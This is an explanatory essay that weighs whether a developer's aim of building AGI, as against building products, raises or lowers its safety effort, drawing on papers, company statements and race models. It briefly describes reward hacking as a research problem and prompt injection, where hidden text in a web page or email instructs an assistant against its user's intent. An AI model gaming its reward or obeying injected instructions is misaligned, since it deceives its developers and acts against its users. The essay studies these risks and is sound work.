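# AGI-Oriented and Deployment-Oriented AI Development and Their Effect on Safety Investment

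## The two ways of building AI and the claim about safety

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which most people mean AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Others say they are building products for particular uses, such as a coding assistant or a service that answers a bank's customers. A common claim links this difference in purpose to safety. According to this claim, aiming at AGI encourages speed over stability because the first company to achieve it stands to gain so much, while aiming at products encourages reliability because customers abandon products that fail.

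Writers on competition between developers often make the first half of the claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing involves "a willingness to sacrifice some amount of safety" for a competitive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building safe AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes both halves of the claim. It argues that firms doing ordinary product research treat safety testing as a cost or delay in reaching adequate quality, while developers racing to AGI often see safety and capability as substitutes, so that more of one means less of the other.

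All three works are about racing, though, which is different from aiming to build AGI. A laboratory could pursue AGI slowly without a rival, and two makers of customer-service software can race each other to market. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and reports that the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Since this was reported of only several programmes, the aim of building AGI cannot by itself explain the dismissal.

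### What counts as AGI

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI, and companies with a stake in the definition wrote the best-known ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares this with two others. Google defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft reports a common view of AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans, whereas the other two require it only to match them, and only Microsoft's covers every task. None of the three specifies whether AI should be compared with the best human at each task, an average person, or someone picked at random.

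Some definitions of AGI use financial measures. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that could get hired, without revealing that it is AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay. Academic definitions are less tied to the market. Fletcher and Khan's survey includes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so high scores that come from vast training on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence.

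The choice of definition changes which companies count as pursuing AGI. A firm that automates office work one job at a time is moving towards AGI as OpenAI defines it, even if the firm never uses the term, but it may be making no progress towards AGI as Chollet defines it.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI as a goal is itself a hazard. It uses the term "generality debt" for the work that builds up when researchers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. It recommends that researchers set several specific goals instead. This position paper gives reasons to expect worse science under an AGI goal but does not measure anyone's safety work.

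### Two ideal types and four signs

AGI-oriented development is work whose stated purpose is to reach AGI or superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), with products as a means or a by-product. Deployment-oriented development is work whose stated purpose is a product or service that does specified tasks for users. Both are ideal types, meaning pure cases that make mixed ones easier to describe. Four observable signs help place a real company between them.

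A company's stated mission is the easiest sign of its approach to find, but it is also the easiest to fake. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the promise of imminent AGI as a sales pitch that keeps investment flowing. A company can also have reasons to tone down its language. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

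How a company measures success is more telling. An AGI-oriented developer looks for capability milestones. In OpenAI's published plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. A deployment-oriented developer tracks how often the system gets its task right and whether customers renew. This is close to what Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls operational rigor, the ability to build and run systems that meet defined standards of performance. Such standards require a defined task. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and argue, in a 2024 abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

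Revenue shows whether a laboratory lives on investors' money or on sales, but it is a weaker guide to the laboratory's goals than it used to be, because a company can have large sales and still pursue a very ambitious research goal. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

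The last sign is what triggers a release. A purely deployment-oriented developer releases a system when it meets the specification for its task. An AGI-oriented developer may release a model because a rival has just done so, or to learn from what the public does with it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends releasing models to learn from public use, which he calls "iterative deployment", on the grounds that society meets each level of capability in turn and adapts. He traces the idea to OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT‑2, an early language model, and now calls that worry misplaced. The two sides of this debate disagree about whether iterative deployment is a safety measure or a reason to release early.

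### How the division arose

The contrast is nearly as old as the field. John McCarthy and colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop, which they based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Nguyen recounts that the proposal never defined intelligence and that researchers went on to work on particular abilities such as reasoning, problem-solving and language. That work led to expert systems, among other things, which apply explicit rules within a narrow field. Such rule-based systems were easy to inspect but broke down outside carefully limited settings.

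In the 1980s the United States government still put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to advance AI in general. The AI Now Institute considers the initiative a failure even by the initiative's own goals. The institute dates the term AGI to 1997, when it was used as a contrast to expert systems, and credits companies like OpenAI with reviving it in the 2010s.

By then DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and later bought by Google, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, had both made building general intelligence their purpose. In its Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

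OpenAI released ChatGPT, its conversational assistant, in November 2022, and huge numbers of people began using it. Altman and Pachocki divide the company's history into a first phase of research towards AGI, a second in which it "became a product company", and a third, now beginning, in which it must make advanced AI cheap and abundant.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before ChatGPT was released, partly because, as Fortune reported, they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. They believed that commercial products threatened caution and that the long-range mission protected it, which is the opposite of the common claim. They had first-hand experience of an AGI laboratory, but they also had a rival company to promote.

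### Where the main developers stand

Companies' official statements of aim are of limited help in telling the two approaches apart. The legal purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not contain the term AGI. The Google DeepMind mission statement quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) doesn't either. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese companies talk about AGI less than American ones and compete more on efficiency and adoption, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions.

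| Developer | Stated aim or position | Date | Source | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit | October 2026 | Anthropic | Mixed: safety mission, frontier research and large sales |
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; a "personal AGI" for everyone | June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Mixed, and changed: AGI research first, products added later |
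| Google DeepMind | To ensure that AI "benefits everyone" and helps with humanity's biggest problems | November 2025 | *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* | Mixed: founded to pursue general intelligence, now part of a product company |
| Microsoft | Treats AGI as a point on the way to something else | 2025 | Fletcher and Khan | Mixed: a software seller that also talks about AGI |
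| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng discusses AGI as a turning point | 2026 | Brookings | Leans towards AGI, on the founder's word |
| Alibaba | Chief executive Eddie Wu discusses AGI; the company builds its Qwen models into consumer services | 2026 | Brookings | Mixed |

OpenAI is the hardest to classify because it has expanded its products while keeping its original ambition to build AGI. Euronews (2026) compared its 2018 and 2026 principles and found that AGI had gone from the central concern to one part of a wider roll-out, which is a fair reading of those two documents. But the plan that followed in June lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

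None of the six is a clear example of deployment-oriented development, which makes the two types hard to compare. Cohere, Writer, AI21 Labs and IBM come closer because they sell language models to businesses, but having business customers is only one of the four signs. Classifying xAI, Meta, Amazon, Magic, Mistral and Z.ai fairly would require a dated statement of each company's aim, compared with its revenue and release practice. Classifying them by reputation would make the argument circular.

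### What "safety" covers

Safety effort means everything a developer does to prevent harm from its systems, including spending, staffing, testing, rules and delay. Two parts of it matter most here. Catastrophic-risk work deals with large-scale harm, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control. Product reliability is how consistently a system does its intended task, without error or harm, in ordinary use. A chatbot that misstates an airline's refund rules is unreliable but poses no catastrophic risk. A model can also be reliable and still pose a catastrophic risk, for example by giving accurate help with a biological weapon.

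The two approaches have different intellectual roots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety tradition to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AGI as a threat to human existence. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and robustness when conditions differ from training. Any software company would want to solve both problems, so the traditions overlap in practice.

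The two approaches differ on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Nguyen argues that developers can improve ordinary performance by measuring it and optimising the measure, with little understanding of why the system works. Aligning very capable systems also involves ensuring that they never do certain things, even in situations no test anticipated, and Nguyen thinks benchmark scores are insufficient for that. A company could therefore make very reliable products while doing almost nothing to prevent catastrophe, which need not be negligent if it only sells a tool for sorting invoices.

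Safety investment is the part of safety effort that one can count as money, staff or computing power. Even this is hard to count, because the same week of an engineer's work may make a product both safer and better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and concludes from it that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, while companies at the frontier neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks. If that is right, the second half of the claim holds for reliability but not for catastrophic risks.

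A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A pause commitment is a promise to stop development or release if a stated danger threshold arrives before adequate safeguards do. Outsiders cannot learn from either what the company spends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded OpenAI's framework as a document and gave it 20% for culture. It quoted the company's mission sentence as evidence on leadership, and marked the framework down partly because its change log describes a move away from safety drills. A promise can also cost nothing for years. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the company does not have to spend anything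 on this commitment until such a rival appears.

### What would show that the aim matters

The claim is that a company's stated aim affects its safety effort by shaping its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight it gives to safety in practice. Finding that AGI-oriented companies spend less on safety than others would not show either that the aim shaped the culture or that the culture shaped the effort.

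Better evidence would come from a company that changed its aim, but not its size, income or legal duties, and then changed its safety effort. Comparisons between companies that differ only in aim would also help, as would internal records showing that managers cut a test to reach AGI sooner and not to meet an ordinary launch date. Real cases are seldom this clear. Gioino (2026) reported that when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, it also removed the safety language from its mission statement, so a later fall in safety effort could come from either change.

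Confounders are third factors that could produce an apparent link between a developer's aim and its safety effort. The most obvious is size. Suppose one developer has revenue of $10 billion and spends $200 million on safety, while another has revenue of $100 million and spends $5 million. The first spends forty times as much, but the second spends a larger share of its revenue, 5% against 2%. Either could look more careful, depending on whether effort is measured by total spending or by share of revenue. Wealth is a separate confounder, because a company can have plenty of investors' money before it sells much. It can spend that money on safety researchers as well as chips, while a poor company may skimp on both, whatever its aim. Regulation can also confound the comparison, because a law that requires only the largest developers to publish safety plans will make them look more conscientious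 than the rest.

Founders' beliefs are harder to account for, since they may lead to both the aim of building AGI and the effort put into safety. Someone convinced that AGI is near and dangerous has a reason to found an AGI company and a reason to spend heavily on safety there. The aim and the spending would then occur together without either causing the other. Staff sort themselves in a similar way. People worried about catastrophe apply to laboratories where they think they can prevent it, while people who like dependable software go elsewhere, so each workplace's culture comes more from who joins than from its mission statement.

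Competitive position may also affect safety decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind an opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If real companies behave the same way, a product company that is behind its competitors may take more safety risks than an AGI laboratory that is ahead.

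## The arguments for and against the link

Critics of AGI give several independent reasons to expect that trying to build it will weaken safety. These concern testing, research habits, haste and the lack of demanding customers. There are also reasons to expect AGI developers to take more care than product companies, or a different kind of care.

### Testing a system with no defined scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers cannot test whether AGI is safe. Engineers test a product against a specification, which states what the product is for and the conditions in which it has to work. Nobody can write one for AGI, because it has no particular use or setting. According to a summary of their paper in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres apply this argument to systems already on sale, which they call "unscoped and thus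 unsafe". They want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

Much of their paper traces the push for AGI to a group of ideologies that they label TESCREAL. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. A reader could reject this whole intellectual history and still accept the testing argument, that an undefined system is untestable.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the argument in terms of safety engineering in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A safety case in that field is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness rules, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Engineers also express acceptable risk as a number,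 which is meaningful only once someone has specified what the system has to do. At the lowest of four standard "safety integrity levels", a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act. At the highest, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times.

AI laboratories reply that they do test models for dangerous capabilities, set limits in frontier safety frameworks and propose their own safety cases. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that these checks address what a model might do by itself or if someone misuses it, not the hazards of the use it was bought for. They add that a claim such as "this model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe" contains no numerical threshold and no definition of catastrophe. This criticism is strong when a laboratory offers its model for military targeting, but weaker when applied to catastrophic-risk work. If the worry is that a model could help somebody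 make a biological weapon, it is right to test for that capability whatever the customer bought the model for.

A more serious problem is that the argument is about the system, not the developer's aim. Any company that sells a general-purpose language model faces the same difficulty, even if it has no interest in AGI. A buyer can also supply the missing specification. For example, an airline that uses a general model to handle refunds can write down its refund rules and test the model against them. Gebru and Torres could respond that developers release their models to the public before any buyer has done this. That is true of a public chatbot, but not of a model in a product that someone has tested for its task.

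Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, draws a milder contrast between two goals of AI research: emulating human behaviour, which he calls AI science, and developing useful applications, which he calls AI engineering. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page about his book from the university's human-computer interaction laboratory, he values both goals but thinks designers make a mistake when they apply the lessons of emulation to applications, making machines resemble people when users would be better off with something comprehensible and predictable. He also argues that more automation need not mean less human control.

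Shneiderman's contrast is a reason to expect bad design habits from AGI laboratories only if building AGI means imitating people. It does not under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because a system could outperform humans at most paid work without resembling them. His two goals also have no direct bearing on how much a company spends on safety.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with what the goal does to researchers. They describe six traps, all of which already exist in AI research and all of which, they argue, get worse when people talk about AGI:

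- Illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts and poorly defined experiments aggravate existing weaknesses in AI research.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that its merits do not justify.
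- Generality debt: researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone important decisions about it.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities and experts from other fields have no say in the goals.

"Supercharging bad science" covers three problems. The first is underspecification. If nobody has defined an ability, nobody can tell whether a test measures it, and researchers still dispute whether benchmarks of "language understanding" measure understanding. The second is confusion between science and engineering. A team that builds a high-scoring system has an engineering result, but presents the score as support for a general claim without saying what result would have counted against it. The third is confusion between exploratory research, which looks for patterns, and confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made beforehand. Researchers who find a pattern and then report it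 as a confirmed prediction overstate their evidence. A vague goal makes all these mistakes easier to make, because almost any good result can pass for progress towards AGI. A developer could collect impressive scores and still not know when its system fails.

The term "generality debt" is modelled on technical debt, the programmers' name for shortcuts that take more work to repair later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its ability to handle unseen data, and the range of inputs it accepts. Most papers that rely on the word never define it. This vagueness leaves questions that must be answered once somebody uses the system for real work. For example, a developer might advertise an assistant that can help with anything, but put off deciding which tasks it must do well, for whom, and how anyone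 would know. A hospital that adopts the assistant then has to answer those questions while staff are already using it. The developer has postponed part of its safety effort, or passed it to the customer.

An obvious reply is to define AGI in terms a developer can test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, which they break down using a psychological theory of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that their tests showed a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that draw on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" instead grades systems separately by depth of performance and breadth of ability.

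Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, because a single unifying aim conflicts with having many specific ones and because no definition could now remove the hype around the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. These are good reasons to distrust announcements that AGI has arrived, but they do not show that a laboratory with a precise definition would test its models less than a product company does.

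Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also give an example that counts against the simple contrast. They note that companies build, market and deploy tools for predictive policing, pre-trial risk assessment and hiring without adequate evidence that the tools work. These tools have narrow, stated purposes that make proper testing possible, but companies can still release them without doing it.

### A prize worth hurrying for

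The AI Now Institute describes AGI as a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. It criticises the reasoning that AGI will bring enormous power or solve problems that nothing else can, and that if one company does not build it, another will. For anyone who accepts this reasoning, a six-month delay for testing could let a competitor build AGI first without making anyone safer.

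The institute rejects the premises, but it worries that people who accept them will excuse almost any harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he argued, people are not set up to coordinate on climate change and AGI has a better chance of solving it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* contrasts AGI with a normal market, in which no sensible firm would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. In a race for AGI, fear that a rival will deploy first can outweigh fear of the explosion.

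Belief in a race may reduce safety investment even if no race exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the rhetoric of a race and an actual race as separate risks, and argues that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. A developer who wrongly believes that a rival is close has the same motive to hurry as one who is right, so it matters who spreads the belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using it in an essay against AI safety regulation. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid AGI development is already leading to corner-cutting.

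Sarah Kreps disagrees in the same collection. She argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so shortening that period through faster development could make the world more stable. Even if she is right about states, her argument does not show that a hurried laboratory will test its models properly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* offers a narrower objection. In its formal model, a lagging state cuts corners when hostility is high and the gap is small, but waits under milder conditions.

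The premises also leave out the possibility that the winner's own system causes a disaster. A developer who thinks AGI could be catastrophic has reason to fear succeeding too early. It could still hurry if it expects rivals to be even more careless, and this is probably the best defence of the argument. But this defence depends on the threat from rivals, so the argument applies much better to developers who think they are racing than to one that believes it has a safe lead.

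### What products reveal about reliability

The other half of the claim is that products encourage reliability. Much of the case for it comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They separate capability from reliability. A system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable but not reliable, and the methods that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. A research laboratory can announce 90% as a success, but customers expect software to work every time. An AI travel agent that books the wrong destination once in ten trips will fail as a product. On this view, a company that depends on customers has to work on the remaining 10%, while a laboratory pursuing milestones can move on to the next capability.

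The gap grows when a task has many steps. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, has a 90% chance of getting each step right. The task has ten steps, every step must succeed, and a mistake in one does not affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance of completing the task is then 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99% per step, and to complete 99% of them it would need about 99.9%. Each improvement requires a tenfold cut in the error rate per step.

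This calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its own mistakes. If the agent detects every failed step and retries it once, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and it completes about 90% of the tasks. But some steps, such as deleting a company's database, allow no second attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor later helped measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, repeating each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and asked the models how confident they were.

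One of their measures, consistency, captures a difference that an average success rate misses. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on each task. A model with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64. Both succeed 90% of the time, but users of the first model can learn which task to avoid.

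Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on more open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues think the structure of the customer-service tasks may have made consistent behaviour easier, but they say the difficulty of the benchmarks could also explain the difference. If structure is the reason, the difference supports the view that a defined scope helps.

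Another of their results is some evidence against the claim about products. The three companies' models performed similarly, which the researchers interpret as an industry-wide plateau. All three companies were selling AI products at the time, so having paying customers had not closed the gap. Customers may have tolerated it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Commercial pressure for reliability should therefore be strongest where nobody reviews the output.

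High-stakes uses do show that kind of caution. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observes that tools for predicting criminal or insurance risk mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. It gives safety as a major reason, since complex models are harder to test for every condition they might meet. Yet the essay's example of what can go wrong is itself a narrow product, a sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in internal tests by its maker, the medical software company Epic.

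In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise both AGI laboratories and product companies. They fault OpenAI and Anthropic for building models and neglecting products, and Google and Microsoft for adding AI to everything in a "panicked race". They blame inadequate testing for the failures of Microsoft's early Sydney chatbot and Google's Gemini image generator. Both companies had decades of experience in selling software. The essay is good evidence that careful product design improves reliability, but wanting to sell a product evidently does not guarantee careful design.

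### Danger as a reason to spend

People who expect AI to become dangerous have more reason to fund safety work than people who expect only a more useful product. AGI developers say they expect danger. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 founding announcement, which the AI Now Institute quotes, that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". A company that believes this should be willing to fund work on catastrophic risk even when no customer has requested it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI.

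The AI Now Institute objects that warnings about existential risk are also good advertising, because a technology that could end humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth investing in. The institute thinks that the people most vocal about this risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Gebru and Torres add that companies can present themselves as "AI safety" organisations while creating unsafe products. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that believing in imminent AGI leads people to trust brittle systems too much and to deploy them where they are unsuitable. If so, fear of future AI could make people less careful with the systems they already use.

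A company that profits from warning about AGI may still sincerely fear it and pay researchers to reduce the danger. Its spending would show whether it funds this work. But a developer that fears AGI and is convinced it would handle the technology better than its rivals also has a reason to buy the computing power to get there first. Belief in the danger is therefore a reason to expect more catastrophic-risk work in total, but not to expect that work to receive a larger share of the budget.

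### Deadlines, engagement and hidden faults

A product company could also neglect safety for purely commercial reasons. A manager who is running late for a launch can often save time by shortening the tests. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its product has a reason to keep features that hold their attention, even if those features harm them. Anthropic's founders feared something like this when they left OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI, made a similar complaint about products when he resigned in 2024.

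Salvaggio compares AI to the Chevrolet Corvair, a 1960s American car whose design outpaced its safety. He argues that AI has inherited the norms of the software industry, which increasingly expects users to decide whether a program is safe enough.

Defenders of product companies can answer that customers punish this behaviour. The Sydney and Gemini failures caused a backlash, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that companies were already changing their approach. But customers can only punish faults they can see, and they can't tell a vulnerable AI assistant from a secure one until an attack succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that companies were paying less attention to hacking than to the other main safety and security problems. Their example was prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or an email gives an assistant instructions that its user never intended.

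Customers may even favor a company that protects them less. In 2024 Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' data without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor called this admirable but predicted that it would put the company at a disadvantage if it moved further into products, because useful assistants have to learn from how people use them.

Better testing would reveal some hidden faults. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into normal use. A bank can do this more easily than someone downloading an app. But even a careful bank has little reason to pay for work on catastrophic risk, though it has good reason to find out whether an assistant misstates account balances.

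### Moving safety money instead of cutting it

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote their paper for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies the effects of automated decisions. They argue that talk of AGI sends safety funding to the wrong problems, not that it reduces that funding.

They trace this to a way of reasoning common among "longtermists", who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. If AI could cause extinction, and if everyone who might ever live counts, then a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs almost anything else. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme certain to save 100,000 people today.

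Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are falsely precise, because they are personal judgements about something unprecedented. They also think the method undervalues indirect harm. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracy and leave societies less able to deal with any later threat.

As evidence, they cite the OpenAI grants, the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and the Alignment Project, a British research programme with several public and private backers. They say companies might welcome these priorities because profits will continue if AI remains controllable and won't matter otherwise, whereas work on emotional manipulation or environmental damage could require a company to change what it sells now. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly complains that attention, resources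 and regulation increasingly go to hypothetical systems while people suffer from existing ones.

However, the money was redirected only if it would otherwise have been spent on work such as auditing hiring software. A foundation worried about extinction might have spent its $336 million on preventing pandemics instead. Loi and colleagues list what funders paid for but do not compare budgets before and after talk of AGI became common, and only the OpenAI grants are clearly a developer's own money. They also accept that the two kinds of research could in theory inform each other. Their argument is more convincing as a prediction that AGI laboratories will devote a larger share of their safety effort to catastrophic risks than product companies do.

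### Four rival hypotheses

These arguments lead to four hypotheses about how a developer's aim affects its safety effort. The predictions below assume that the developers are similar in size and wealth and face the same laws.

| Hypothesis | Main reasoning behind it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI aims lower safety effort | Vague goals are hard to test, and a decisive prize rewards haste | AGI-oriented developers do less safety work overall, and a company that turns towards AGI cuts back |
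| AGI aims raise safety effort | People who expect danger pay to prevent it, while product deadlines squeeze testing | AGI-oriented developers do more safety work overall, and a company that turns towards products cuts back |
| AGI aims change the kind of safety effort | Customers pay for the reliability they can see, while fear of catastrophe directs money to long-term risks | AGI-oriented developers do more catastrophic-risk work and less work on reliability, and the totals may be similar |
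| Aims matter little beside competition, leadership and law | Companies with different aims face the same rivals, customers and regulators | Developers in similar positions make similar efforts whatever their aims, and the effort changes when a rival, a chief executive or a law changes |

Researchers who measure only one kind of safety work could easily mistake a shift from one kind to another for a rise or fall in the total. Suppose an AGI laboratory and a product company each employ 100 people on safety. The laboratory assigns 70 to catastrophic risks and 30 to reliability, while the company assigns 10 to catastrophic risks and 90 to reliability. Counting only catastrophic-risk staff would make the laboratory look seven times as careful as the company, while counting only reliability staff would make the company look three times as careful as the laboratory.

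Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are similarly reliable, which weakly supports the hypothesis that a company's aims matter little to its safety work. All three companies pursue both AGI and deployment, so their models might perform alike even if aims mattered a great deal. The evidence would be stronger if a new law or chief executive greatly changed a company's safety work while its aim stayed the same.

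## Models and experiments on competing developers

Arguments about haste are based on the assumption that a developer gives up some safety when it speeds up. Economists use game theory to work out how much safety it gives up. In a typical model, each developer divides its effort or money between speed and safety, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

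These models represent a developer's view of what it is building with three quantities: the size of the prize, how much the loser keeps, and the harm a disaster would cause. A developer that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance will assume a huge prize and almost nothing for the loser, while one that sells accounting software will assume that several sellers can make a profit.

### The original race model

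*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

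Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. The belief that the winner of an AGI race takes everything would work through this number, because it makes losing look worse.

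The incentive to cut corners also depends on how much doing so helps a team win. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so teams gain little by skimping on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, similarly finds that racing is hardly worth the risk when technological uncertainty is high. A country that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and gains an advantage of 0.15 divided by the level of uncertainty. If two countries are equally capable and only one races, the racer wins 73% of the time when uncertainty is 0.15, but only 52% of the time when it is 1.5.

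Armstrong and colleagues also found that giving teams more information can increase the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams compensate by taking risks. It is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, because a leader with a close rival then takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

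### Racing for something with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger part of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

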